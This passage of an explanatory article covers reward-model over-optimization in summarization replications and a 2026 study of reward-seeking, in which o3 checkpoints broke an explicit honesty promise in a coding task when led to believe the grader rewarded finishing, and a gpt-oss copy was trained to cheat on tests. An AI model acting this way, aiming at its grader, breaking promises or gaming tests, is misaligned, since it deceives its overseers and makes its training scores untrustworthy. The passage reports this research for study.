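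Two of the runs with the smallest model over-optimized by accident. Their policies reached divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. They earned higher rewards than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20 percent of the time. The policies had started running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

These runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, the same as OpenAI's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which had drifted only 18 nats. A coefficient that worked in one project therefore doesn't guarantee a safe distance in another, where the reward model and its scores may be different. Runs within this project differed only in the random seed.

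A weak reward model probably contributed. The smallest one predicted labelers' choices 63 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the largest. It agreed with GPT-3.5 about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. This fits the 2022 finding that smaller reward models tolerate less optimization. But the policy was also smaller in these runs, and the team did not vary the two sizes separately.

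Neither rebuild tested whether better labels would have prevented the copying. Even the second, which covered summaries, used labels that OpenAI had collected from trained labelers. It also used an AI judge for its final comparisons, so its win rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

### When a model considers its grader

In all the episodes from 2019 to 2021, a policy could learn to score well without representing who or what was scoring it. For example, copying whole sentences earned more reward, so training made it more common. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a different behavior, reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on beliefs about what that grader rewards.

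This is difficult to measure, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Any difference in the copies' behavior would then have to come from their beliefs about the grader and the leadership.

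They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that taught capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke that promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
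| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted something else. The reasoning it wrote before acting often made this choice explicit.

One alternative explanation is that later versions simply absorb new documents more readily. To check, the researchers also gave models documents about coding-style preferences, such as double quotes over single ones. During training, the models increasingly favored the grader's style over users' or developers'. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less. The result therefore seems specific to graders, though its strength varied between tests.

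Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a copy trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points and the copy's by 86.

These results don't show how often the released o3, which did have safety training, acted this way. The documents may also have affected the models in unintended ways. The early version broke its promise less often after training on either set, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

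Nobody ran a test like this on GPT-2, and nothing in its published outputs suggests that it represented a labeler or a reward model. If OpenAI had trained the copying summarizer on documents claiming that labelers hated copied text, the summarizer would probably have kept copying until new rewards changed its behavior. The late version of o3 changed its behavior without new rewards. A model like that might stop misbehaving only where it predicts a grader would object, and its training scores could match those of a model that had stopped completely.
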